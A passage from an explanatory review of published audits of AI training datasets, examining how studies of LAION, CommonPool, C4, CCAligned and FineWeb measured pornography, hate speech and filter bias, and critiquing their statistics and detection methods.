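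The builders of Tiny Images could have tried a smaller remedy. ImageNet's builders had reviewed their own WordNet labels for people and concluded that only 158 of 2,832 should stay, and Prabhu and Birhane had suggested a similar review for Tiny Images. Such a review would have removed the slurs, but not offensive pictures with harmless labels, which the builders said they couldn't find. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that even a few such pictures can cancel the advantage of a dataset's size. That claim is too strong for object recognition, where a few bad pictures barely affect accuracy, but it describes the builders' position well, because they couldn't vouch for the dataset and had no practical way to change that.

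### Pornography behind harmless words in LAION-400M

LAION-400M has 414 million captions in site owners' own words, rather than a list of labels that auditors could read through. For their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues typed words such as "big", "small", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) into LAION's search page. The results included pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some searches returned scenes of sexual violence or doctored pictures of famous women.

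The search results prove that the pictures were in the dataset, but they don't show how common they were. The search page used CLIP to rank pictures by how well they matched a word, so a bias in CLIP could have pushed pornography to the top even if the dataset contained very little of it. LAION had estimated that less than 1 per cent of the images were explicit.

The team therefore downloaded the tables for the whole dataset and searched the captions directly for chosen words. One was "Desi", which people from South Asia use for themselves and their culture. For each match, the team checked whether the caption or web address also contained any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

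| Word in caption | Captions | With a listed term | Share | Also tagged explicit or unsure by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34% | 2,455 (7%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16% | 1,136 (7%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28% | 6,642 (18%) |

The most quoted figure is that 34.1 per cent of the "Desi" captions contained a sexual term, but some of the terms are ambiguous. "Hot" would count in a caption for a hot desi curry recipe, and "adult" would count in one for a nun costume in adult sizes.

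A second, possibly larger problem is that the software may have matched terms inside longer words, such as "hot" in "photo" and "hotel", or "sex" in "unisex". The team must have matched "Desi" as a whole word, because otherwise every caption containing "design" would have counted, and there are surely far more than 34,516 of those. For the seven terms, however, Birhane and colleagues write only that they checked whether any of them "existed" in the caption or address, and web addresses have no spaces between words. If the software matched parts of longer strings, it counted every picture stored in a folder called "photos" as pornographic. The table also has no row for a neutral word such as "French", which would have shown how often the terms turn up anyway.

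Of the 11,782 "Desi" entries with a listed term, LAION's software tagged only 164 as explicit, 2,291 as unsure and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the tags are unreliable. The disagreement could just as well mean that the word list is unreliable, and probably both are, since the software also missed most of the explicit images in LAION's own hand check.

The last column of the table is a more cautious measure because it counts only entries that both methods flagged as suspicious. It is still at least 7 per cent for each word. For "Latina", 2.4 per cent of the captions contained a listed term and belonged to entries that LAION had tagged outright as explicit, more than twice LAION's estimate for the whole dataset. The audit is therefore good evidence that pornography was concentrated around some ordinary words for women, but the figure of 34 per cent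 may be much too high.

Birhane and colleagues used their word list to show that the problem was common, and wrote that a real filter would have to be much more sophisticated. They had also found many harmless pictures with obscene or insulting captions, and no image filter can catch such captions. They pointed to Conceptual Captions, an earlier Google dataset, as a better example. Its builders checked both the pictures and the text for pornography and profanity. The image filters alone discarded more than 65 per cent of the candidates.

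### Measuring hate speech in captions

LAION's next English dataset, LAION-2B-en, was more than five times as large. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether it also contained a larger share of hateful captions. They published a shorter conference version later that year as *Into the LAION's Den*.

The team drew 100,000 random captions from each file in the two datasets, which gave 3.2 million captions from the 32 files of LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the 128 files of LAION-2B-en. They then used pysentimiento, software trained to detect racism and misogyny, to give each caption three scores between 0 and 1. The scores estimate how likely the caption is to be hateful, to target a specific person or group, and to be aggressive.

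The Hate Content Rate (HCR) is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold t:

HCR(t) = 100 × (captions with a score above t) / (all captions in the sample)

For the main comparison, the team set the threshold t to 0.5 and counted a caption if any of its three scores was higher. One caption in LAION-400M, a complaint that President Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 for hateful, 0.024 for targeted and 0.449 for aggressive, so it counted. Another caption, a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, counted because it scored 0.517 for aggressive, though few people would call it hate speech. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would exclude the second caption but not the first.

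| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| HCR at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Captions this implies in the whole dataset | about 1.2 million | about 8 million |

Both papers announce that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%". This figure comes from the two nearest ends of the confidence intervals, the top of the range for LAION-400M and the bottom of the range for LAION-2B-en:

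(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 0.12

The team reports 12.26 per cent, presumably from unrounded numbers. This estimate is cautious because it uses the closest ends of the two ranges. The central figures give a rise of 0.046 / 0.298, or about 15 per cent. The preprint includes the division by 0.304, but the conference version omits it, which makes the formula look wrong.

Birhane and colleagues label these figures inconsistently. They first give 0.298 and 0.344 per cent as the rates for captions that exceed the threshold on any of the three scores, but later in the same papers they use these figures for the hateful score alone. Both labels can be right only if almost every targeted or aggressive caption also scored as hateful. The caption about the trousers did not (its hateful score was 0.401), so one of the labels is probably wrong. This doesn't affect the direction of the change, because the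 rates for all three scores were higher in LAION-2B-en.

### What remains after removing explicit images

Many users of LAION-2B-en remove explicit images before training. To test whether this also removes the hateful captions, the team split its sample at an unsafe score of 0.5, the threshold LAION recommended.

Captions scored above 0.5 for hatefulness on 6.25 per cent of the explicit images and 0.24 per cent of the rest, so a caption was about 26 times as likely to score that high if its image was explicit. This makes sense, since pornographic captions often demean the women they describe.

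Explicit images are a small part of the dataset, so removing them lowers the overall rate of hateful captions only from 0.344 to 0.24 per cent. That leaves more than 5 million hateful captions, roughly two-thirds of the original number. Birhane and colleagues call these "trace amounts", which is fair as a percentage. When they read some of the remaining captions, they found threats of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. They recommend, as they did in 2021, filtering images and text together.

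They also object that some LAION releases give each image a fixed tag instead of a score. A model that illustrates children's stories needs a stricter threshold than one that makes stock photos. If each entry had several raw scores, users could set the threshold themselves.

### Does hate grow with scale?

The preprint's title refers to "scaling laws", and the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow research as AI companies scale LLM datasets they scale hate too* (2023) said that companies were "disproportionately scaling the amount of hateful content". This is right in the narrow sense that LAION-2B-en has 5.6 times as many captions as LAION-400M but about 6.5 times as many that pysentimiento flags. It is much less clear whether the larger size caused the higher rate.

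The rise is also small in absolute terms, at 0.046 percentage points. Out of 100,000 captions, pysentimiento flagged 298 in the older dataset and 344 in LAION-2B-en. At the older rate, LAION-2B-en would have had about 6.9 million flagged captions, and the higher rate adds about 1.1 million.

Size alone can't raise the HCR. A random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have the same HCR as the whole. In the team's figures, the rates in the dataset's 128 files range from 0.297 to 0.382 per cent, about as much variation as chance would produce in samples of 100,000. So LAION must have collected or filtered the larger dataset differently.

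One known change is that LAION lowered the CLIP cut-off for English captions from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause and criticise LAION for not explaining it. They suspect that LAION wanted to get past 5 billion entries. Neither paper reports testing how much the cut-off matters, but anyone with the original tables could do so, because they list the CLIP similarity of every pair. If removing the pairs with a similarity below 0.3 brought the HCR of LAION-2B-en back down to about 0.3 per cent, the looser cut-off would explain the rise.

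Birhane and colleagues also suggest that LAION's software may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it looked for more pages. This explanation best fits the idea that scaling up makes a dataset worse, since anyone who keeps adding data eventually has to accept poorer sources. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis by comparing the websites in the two datasets.

A third possibility is that LAION-2B-en contains more pornography than LAION-400M. Captions of explicit images are so much more likely than other captions to count as hateful that the share of explicit images would have to be only about 0.8 percentage points higher to produce the whole rise. LAION put that share below 1 per cent in LAION-400M and at 2.9 per cent in LAION-2B-en. It measured the two with different software, so the difference may not be real. If it is, it would be more than large enough to explain the rise in "hate",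 which would then be mostly a rise in pornography with demeaning captions. That would still be a problem, but a stricter image filter would do more to reduce it than to reduce racist propaganda.

Duplicate entries could also affect the HCR. The team cites research that found that nearly 30 per cent of LAION-2B-en, about 700 million pairs, were duplicates. If websites copy pornographic spam more often than ordinary pictures, the same few captions could be counted many times and raise the HCR.

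Statistical tests can't establish which of these explanations is correct. The team compared the rates of all 160 files and found that chance was extremely unlikely to produce such a difference, but the confidence intervals had already shown that. Each dataset provides only one observation about scale, and two observations are too few to establish a scaling law.

A single classifier, pysentimiento, produced all the scores, and neither paper reports a hand-checked random sample of the flagged captions. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless captions, about a third of the flagged captions in LAION-400M would be false alarms. Such errors affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison. If false alarms were equally common in both datasets, removing them would make the relative rise larger, because the same 0.046-point increase would start from a smaller base. But the classifier may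 make more mistakes on some subjects or kinds of English, and the two datasets may contain different proportions of these.

Birhane and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They note that nobody had studied how well pysentimiento works on different varieties of English, and they cite findings that hate-speech classifiers trained on common datasets flag African-American English too often. They name other tools that could be used to repeat the measurement, and they published their scores for all 16 million captions so that others could compare results. They also show that LAION-2B-en has the higher rate at every threshold, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 0.5.

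They defend their use of samples by citing limited resources. Downloading LAION-2B-en alone takes 6.2 terabytes of storage. They argue that even companies that could afford to check everything check only samples when the subject is ethics, although those companies train on the whole dataset.

No independent team appears to have repeated the measurement with another classifier. The closest follow-up, by some of the same researchers, examined models rather than captions. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found that moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en made larger models more likely to label photographs of Black and Latino men as criminals, but smaller models less likely to do so. The effect of more data therefore may not follow a simple rule.

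Whatever caused the rise, the 2023 comparison suggests that an audit of one dataset is a poor guide to the next, even when the same organisation builds both from the same archive. Applying LAION-400M's rate to LAION-2B-en gives an estimate of at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the direct sample of LAION-2B-en implies at least 7.9 million.

### Whom the CLIP filter excludes

Filtering can also remove material unintentionally. DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, tested its own models for one kind of harm, classifying human faces as non-human. *DataComp* (2023) reports that this happened in at most 0.1 per cent of cases for any group. The test can't show whether filtering had made some groups rarer in the training data.

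*Who's in and who's out?* examined which kinds of image-text pairs the CLIP filter keeps. The researchers took a CommonPool sample of 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30 per cent whose captions best fit their images, as DataComp's builders had done. They then compared the pass rate, or share kept, for each kind of pair.

Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the CLIP filter less often than captions that mention other groups. A likely explanation is that a photograph rarely shows that someone is gay, so CLIP can score a truthful caption that mentions it as a poor match. C4's blocklist had a similar effect on web text, probably because it contained sexual words.

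The filter also seemed to favour stereotypes. Captions that combined words for Asian or Latin American people with words for women passed more often than those that combined them with words for men. For European people, it was the other way round. The word "technology" improved a caption's chance of passing more if the caption was about men, and "queen" and "girl" improved it more if the caption was about women.

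The researchers ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 of the pictures and used the 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42.1 per cent more faces male than female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9 per cent, and the female share had fallen from about 41 to 38 per cent. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", because filtering further reduced the share of a group that was already underrepresented.

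A second method, which grouped faces by their CLIP embeddings, showed a smaller change in the same direction. Of the 3,070 faces it labelled male, 847 passed, compared with 608 of the 2,444 it labelled female, so the male surplus grew from about 26 to 39 per cent. Girls and very young women passed more often than males of the same age, but from the age of 20 men passed more often. Pass rates were especially low for women whom the software judged to be older.

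The filter's tendency to favour the largest group did not hold for race. Faces that the embedding method labelled white made up two-thirds of the sample, but they passed less often than those it labelled Latino or Black. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate.

Language made a much larger difference. English captions were 35.5 per cent of the unfiltered sample, and 48 per cent of them passed, compared with 30 per cent of all captions, so they must have made up about 57 per cent of what remained. English did best, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions. Among the other languages, those from Western Europe passed more often than most, and captions from websites with non-Western country domains generally passed less often than those from Western ones.

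These results don't prove that CLIP rejects an entry because of the person in it. The study notes that some groups may appear more often on websites with good captions, which would raise their pass rates under any filter of this kind. The software that guessed people's gender, age and race from their faces also makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data is trained on fewer pictures of the groups with lower pass rates.

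The researchers also checked how much sexual content remained after DataComp's builders had filtered for explicit images and text. Of about 400,000 entries whose websites the researchers could categorise, 4,104 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as unsafe for work, a category that also covers violence and extremism. They read the captions of those entries and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Five of the 211 contained words that suggested minors, and the researchers decided not to look at the images.

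The CLIP filter passed only 11 of the 211 explicit captions, or 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of everything from those sites. So it worked quite well against them in this small sample, although nobody designed it for that, perhaps because many were strings of keywords that didn't describe their pictures.

Even a low pass rate leaves a lot of material in a pool of 12.8 billion. The study estimates that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would remain after both kinds of filter, and gives this as a 95 per cent confidence interval. That range is too narrow for an estimate based on eleven captions. Treating the eleven as a random count gives roughly 180,000 to 630,000. Even this wider range is a minimum, because the researchers read only English captions, didn't examine the pictures and looked only at sites Cloudflare had already classed as unsafe.

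## Hate speech and sexual content in text corpora

The captions in LAION-2B-en average about a dozen words. A web page can have thousands, and may quote a racist speech, condemn it and carry abusive reader comments underneath. To give a rate of hate speech for a text corpus, auditors have to decide how much hateful language makes a whole page count, and they have done so in very different ways.

### Three detectors on the same pages

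Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled a random 1 per cent of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 snapshot. They filtered the sample by language and ran three hate-speech detectors on the remaining 5,835,339 pages.

| Detector | How it works | Pages flagged | What it tended to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIMIT | A neural network trained on Twitter and Reddit posts | 5.24% | Pornography with violence against particular ethnic groups |
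| HateSonar | An older statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts | 4.02% | Debates about racial supremacy, racial conspiracy theories |
| Word list | Flags a page with at least three terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful expressions | 6.38% | Racial slurs |

The detectors often flagged different pages, so their similar percentages don't confirm one another. Each found clear hate speech that the others missed. The share of pages flagged by at least one detector could be anywhere from 6.38 per cent, if the word list flagged every page the other two did, to 15.64 per cent, if no two detectors flagged the same page. The word list's results matched HateSonar's more closely than DELIMIT's, which Luccioni and Viviano attribute to the word list and HateSonar both relying on word counts.

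The figure from the word list also depends heavily on how many listed terms a page must contain to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano report results at three thresholds for this list and for a list of sexual terms taken from adult websites.

| Terms required | Pages flagged for hate | Pages flagged for sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 17.78% | 2.36% |
| 3 or more | 6.38% | 1.36% |
| 10 or more | 1.16% | 0.73% |

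Raising the threshold from one term to ten divides the hate figure by 15 but the sexual figure by only 3. Pornographic pages repeat their vocabulary, so many of them still meet the threshold of ten. Most pages with a term from the hate list contain only one or two, and some of those terms are probably quoted or have a second, innocent meaning. Luccioni and Viviano chose a threshold of three because they knew that word lists raise many false alarms. That choice is sensible, but it is part of the reason the word list's results were close to those of the two classifiers. With a threshold of one or ten, the word list would have disagreed with both.

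The thresholds also don't adjust for page length. The average page in the sample had about 20 kilobytes of text, or roughly 3,000 words. A long forum thread counts as hate speech if three of its 200 participants use a slur, but a short page consisting of two slurs and a threat does not.

Luccioni and Viviano found no other text detector for sexual content to compare with their list, so the 2.36 per cent figure comes from one method at its loosest setting.

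### Filtering by perplexity

Many corpus builders filter pages by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The builder first trains a small model on text of good quality, usually Wikipedia. The model then reads a web page and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the probabilities of the page's N words are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

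Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/50 to the words of a four-word text. The product of these probabilities is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A page that reads like Wikipedia gets a lower perplexity than a jumble of keywords.

Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into three equal groups by perplexity and compared the most Wikipedia-like third with the least.

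| | All pages | Low perplexity ("high quality") | High perplexity ("low quality") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Keeping only the third of pages with the lowest perplexity would reduce the share of pages with ten or more sexual terms by 89 per cent. The share with three or more hate terms would fall by 3 per cent and the share flagged by HateSonar by 14 per cent, while the share flagged by DELIMIT would rise by 10 per cent.

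Because the three groups are equal in size, the middle group's rates can be calculated from the others. DELIMIT must have flagged about 4.3 per cent of it, and the word list about 4.7 per cent. By both measures, the middle group had less hate speech than the group that was supposed to be the best.

The likely reason is that perplexity measures style. Many pornographic pages are strings of keywords and video titles, which look nothing like an encyclopedia, while a racist essay can have ordinary grammar. Wikipedia also has long articles about racism and ethnic conflict, so a model trained on it assigns their vocabulary a higher probability. Some of the flagged pages in the best third may be serious writing about hate speech, which none of the three detectors reliably distinguishes from hate speech itself.

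### What C4's blocklist threw away

C4's builders relied on their blocklist instead. Dodge and colleagues examined what it removed, along with the text that stayed and the metadata.

The metadata cover the source, age and location of the pages. In a sample of pages from C4, 51.3 per cent came from servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. Many sites rent servers abroad, so a server's location is only a rough guide to the writer's, but the gap is too large for foreign hosting to explain all of it.

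One test of the text itself looked for a kind of bias that no blocklist can detect, by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention an ethnic group. Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles.

Dodge and colleagues examined a random sample of 100,000 documents that only the blocklist had removed. They used software to sort the documents into 50 groups, based on the words that set each document apart from the others. Only 16 of the groups were largely sexual, and these held 31 per cent of the documents. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

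If the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million documents that the blocklist removed were not mainly sexual. Some of these may have been removed as intended, because the list also targets hateful and obscene language, and a group about politics can include vicious documents. The 31 per cent figure counts whole groups, so it leaves out sexual documents that the software placed in other groups.

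The team then asked which identities the removed documents mentioned. It used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / (P(mentioned) × P(removed)) ]

The PMI is 0 if mentioning an identity is unrelated to a document's removal, and positive if the blocklist removed documents mentioning that identity more often than chance would predict. The blocklist removed 7.6 per cent of all documents. If it had removed 30.4 per cent of those that mention some group, four times the overall rate, the PMI would be about 1.4. Of the identities tested, words for sexual orientations had the highest values, well above words for races and ethnic groups.

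Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents to see whether the removals were justified. Among those mentioning "lesbian", 22 per cent were neither offensive nor sexual, and among those mentioning "gay", 36 per cent. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships, which left fewer ordinary texts about gay people in the corpus.

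### The dialect figures

The audit's best-known result is about dialects of English.

| Dialect category | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Web pages rarely state the author's race, and Dodge and colleagues thought it unethical to guess. They used a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. Those researchers matched the locations with census data on race and ethnicity so that the model could learn which words are typical of areas where particular groups live. The model gives each document a probability for each of the four categories, and Dodge and colleagues chose the most probable one.

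The percentages therefore describe styles of writing, not the authors' identities, so a Black journalist's article in standard English counts as White-aligned. The model was trained on short, informal posts and may not work as well on long, edited pages. Assigning each document to its most probable dialect also hides doubtful cases, since a document with a probability of 0.30 for one dialect and 0.28 for another counts fully towards the first.

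A more serious problem is that the dialect model and the blocklist may respond to the same words. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. A document containing it is more likely to be classed as African American English and is certain to be removed. Rap lyrics and pornographic text that imitates the dialect would raise the removal rate in the same way. This overlap could explain part of the difference between 42 and 6.2 per cent. The harm is still real, because a blocklist that treats a group's everyday vocabulary as obscene will remove that group's writing.

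The rates don't quite fit the totals either. White-aligned English makes up nearly all of C4, so the overall removal rate should be close to 6.2 per cent, but it was 7.6 per cent. Perhaps the model failed to classify some documents.

By these figures, C4 contains only about 255,000 documents in African American English, and the blocklist removed about 185,000 more. Without the blocklist, the dialect's share would have been about 0.11 per cent instead of 0.07. The blocklist made the dialect much rarer in C4, but most of that rarity was already present in the filtered crawl.

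Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all when building web corpora. Their evidence supports this for lists that delete a whole document over one word. It applies less to lists with a higher threshold, like Luccioni and Viviano's, or to lists used only to choose documents for closer inspection.

### The websites in C4

In 2023, Washington Post journalists examined where C4's text came from, work they describe in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, who had recreated C4, first gave them a list of its 1,000 largest sites. These supplied only 8 per cent of the text, so the journalists asked for the full list of 15.7 million. They used an analytics company's data to sort about 10 million of the sites by subject. Many of the rest no longer existed.

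Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Google's patent site was the largest source, with 0.46 per cent of the text, followed by Wikipedia, the document-sharing site Scribd and the New York Times. The Russian state broadcaster RT and the far-right news site Breitbart were among the top 200. A white supremacist forum ranked 27,505th. A forum known for harassment campaigns supplied 0.00004 per cent of the text, or about 62,000 of the corpus's 156 billion words and punctuation marks.

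Even the four largest sites together supplied less than 1 per cent of C4. These figures are inconsistent with Gizmodo's claim that it "mostly relied on some heinous sources". But pages from hateful sites could get past the blocklist, as the forums' pages did. The journalists also spent days checking and masking site names that contained slurs and obscenities, which got through because C4's filters weren't applied to web addresses.

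A list of sites is still a crude guide to content, because abusive comments under a newspaper article count towards the newspaper. Searching the text for particular words can flag harmless pages, since a word can appear for many reasons. The journalists found 72,000 mentions of "swastika", at most one for every 5,000 documents, and some of these must come from history lessons or from pages about Hinduism and Buddhism, in which the symbol is sacred.

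### Toxic language in ten corpora

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, applied the same tests to ten corpora to compare their contents. They measured toxic language in two ways. They ran a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter on every sentence, and counted a document as toxic if any of its sentences was classified as toxic. Separately, they searched for words from a list compiled by other researchers. The average lengths below are calculated from the sizes they report.

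| Corpus | Average length (words and punctuation marks) | Toxic by classifier | Toxic by word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (captions) | 13 | 1.09% | 0.89% |
| C4 | 420 | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual successor to C4 | 690 | 6.09% | 0.15% |
| OpenWebText | 970 | 16.47% | 13.8% |
| RedPajama | 1,100 | 10.3% | 7.88% |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 5,300 | 9.56% | 17.0% |

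C4's two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. The word list finds almost nothing in C4 because it overlaps with the blocklist that C4's builders already applied. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier detects subtler toxic language that no word list would catch. That is probably true of some documents, but others may be false positives. The paper's results for science show how common those could be.

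The word list flags one in six documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, making it the most toxic of the ten corpora by that measure. This is probably an overestimate, because papers are long and discuss subjects like sexual health and racism in plain terms. The classifier has a similar problem with long documents, because it flags a whole document if it flags any sentence in it. If it wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 2,000, it would wrongly flag 0.05 per cent of one-sentence captions, about 1 per cent of 20-sentence C4 documents and about 12 per cent of 250-sentence papers. That error rate alone would account for the classifier's whole figure for peS2o.

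Counting offensive mentions per million words removes the effect of document length and changes the ranking of the corpora. The possibly offensive terms for minorities that Elazar and colleagues counted occur about once per million words in C4, 15 times in RedPajama, 19 times in OpenWebText and 91 times in LAION-2B-en. LAION-2B-en looks cleanest when one counts documents because its captions are so short that very few contain any given word, but a larger share of its words are offensive. This agrees with the findings of Birhane and colleagues about pornographic captions.

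The counts also show that C4's blocklist covered obscenity far more thoroughly than slurs. In the whole corpus, Elazar and colleagues found only 47 offensive terms that don't refer to a minority, but 158,000 that may insult one.

### Languages other than English

Almost all of this work is about English, for which there are many detectors. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) instead had 51 volunteers, who together spoke about 70 languages, read samples from 205 collections of text in five multilingual datasets. For each collection, a volunteer read up to 100 randomly chosen lines, judged whether they were usable text in the right language, and flagged anything offensive or pornographic.

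CCAligned was by far the worst of the five datasets. It consists of sentence pairs from web pages whose addresses differ only in the language code, which suggests that one page is a translation of the other. On average across the 65 languages examined, 5.3 per cent of its lines were pornographic, and the figure was above 10 per cent in 11 of them. The averages for the other four datasets ranged from 0 to 0.63 per cent. In 44 of the 65 languages, fewer than half of CCAligned's lines were usable.

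When Kreutzer and colleagues weighted CCAligned's languages by size, the share of pornography fell from 5.3 to 2.9 per cent, which means it was more concentrated in the smaller languages. Spam is the probable explanation. Operators of adult sites can use machine translation to publish the same pages in dozens of languages, and these pages can make up a large share of what a crawler finds in a language with few websites. A single overall percentage can therefore make a dataset look much cleaner than it is in smaller languages.

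The percentages are rough. If 10 of 100 lines are pornographic, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5 to 17 per cent, and if none are, it could still be as high as 3 per cent. The volunteers found almost no other offensive content, only 0.01 per cent in CCAligned, but some of them didn't know the language and worked with dictionaries. They could probably recognise pornographic spam this way, but would have been much less likely to recognise an ethnic insult.

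Checking a sample of lines by hand is quick enough that dataset builders have little excuse for not doing it. An English speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English lines. The hardest cases took about two hours for a volunteer who didn't know the language.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit Chinese text without a fixed list of words. Language models divide text into units called tokens, which developers usually choose by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. A phrase that thousands of spam pages repeat can therefore become a single token, and an auditor can find it by reading the tokens produced from only a sample of the corpus. The method suits the Chinese web, where, according to Zhang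 and colleagues, undesirable content is often implicit and changes quickly.

The researchers applied the method to 11 open Chinese corpora and to the Chinese text in six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. They describe the pollution in the corpora as widespread but uneven. They describe the web snapshots as highly polluted and say the polluted content changed over the years. A word list from 2021 would presumably miss much of the newer material. The method has the opposite weakness to a classifier's, because it misses hateful sentences that were written only once and so never become tokens.

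### Language models as detectors

A language model can judge a page's purpose, which a word list cannot. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 3 million English pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl released in 2024. The model labeled each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages discuss the harm, like a news report about a riot or a guide to recovering from an eating disorder, while toxic pages promote it. Pornography also counts as toxic.

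| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Sexual content, toxic | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Any of the five harms, toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Any of the five harms, topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The figure for sexual content in Common Crawl is close to Luccioni and Viviano's 2.36 per cent, but the figure for hate is at least 20 times lower than any of their three. Although the two audits used different snapshots, changes in the web can't explain such a large gap for hate when the sexual content figures are so close. The gap comes mainly from the definition of hate. Even adding the topical pages gives only 1.4 per cent, so the older detectors must also have flagged many pages that GPT-4o classified as unrelated to hate or violence.

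FineWeb is hardly less toxic than raw Common Crawl. Its filters removed more than half of the sexual content, but the share of toxic pages about self-harm rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent. Across the three corpora, 91 per cent of such pages concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Mendu and colleagues point out that the quality filters behind C4 and FineWeb discard many shopping pages. Removing these harmless pages increases the share of everything else, including news and health advice, some of it dangerous. The perplexity filter had a similar effect on hate speech.

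To test GPT-4o's labels, two experts independently labelled 491 pages and discussed their disagreements. Of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic, 87 per cent were toxic according to the experts (its precision), and it found 79 per cent of the pages the experts labelled toxic (its recall). Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google, had a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 51 per cent. GPT-4o did very well on sexual content, but for hate and violence its precision was 73 per cent and its recall 61 per cent. It had the most trouble with pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

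Those 491 pages are not representative of the web as a whole. Nearly 9 per cent of them were toxic pages about hate and violence, roughly 30 times the share that GPT-4o found in C4 and FineWeb. Because toxic pages are rarer among ordinary pages, GPT-4o's precision would usually be lower there. But the researchers had picked many of the harmless test pages because they were about sensitive subjects, and ordinary pages are easier to classify. Finding out which effect is larger would require checking a random sample of the flagged pages by hand.

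The labels also depend on the model used. Mendu and colleagues refined their instructions on GPT-4o. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash had a recall of 55 per cent, and a smaller model from DeepSeek had a recall of 3 per cent. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model would probably judge pages better, but an auditor would have to test it before comparing its results with these.

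Running a large model on every page of a corpus is expensive, so the team trained a much smaller one, HarmFormer, on 253,000 of the labelled pages. HarmFormer found 81 per cent of the pages that GPT-4o had flagged as toxic overall, but only 44 per cent of those it had flagged for hate and violence. GPT-4o had found 61 per cent of the pages that the experts considered toxic in this category. If HarmFormer finds none of the pages that GPT-4o missed, it finds 0.44 × 0.61, or about 27 per cent, of the hateful or violent pages. A dataset builder could use HarmFormer to remove pornography, but most of the hate speech would probably remain.

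By now, auditors have measured C4 in enough ways to show how much the method matters:

| Measure of C4 | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues' word list | 0.01% |
| Mendu and colleagues, toxic for hate and violence | 0.3% |
| Mendu and colleagues, toxic for any of five harms | 2.1% |
| Elazar and colleagues' classifier | 5.75% |

### Searching a whole corpus

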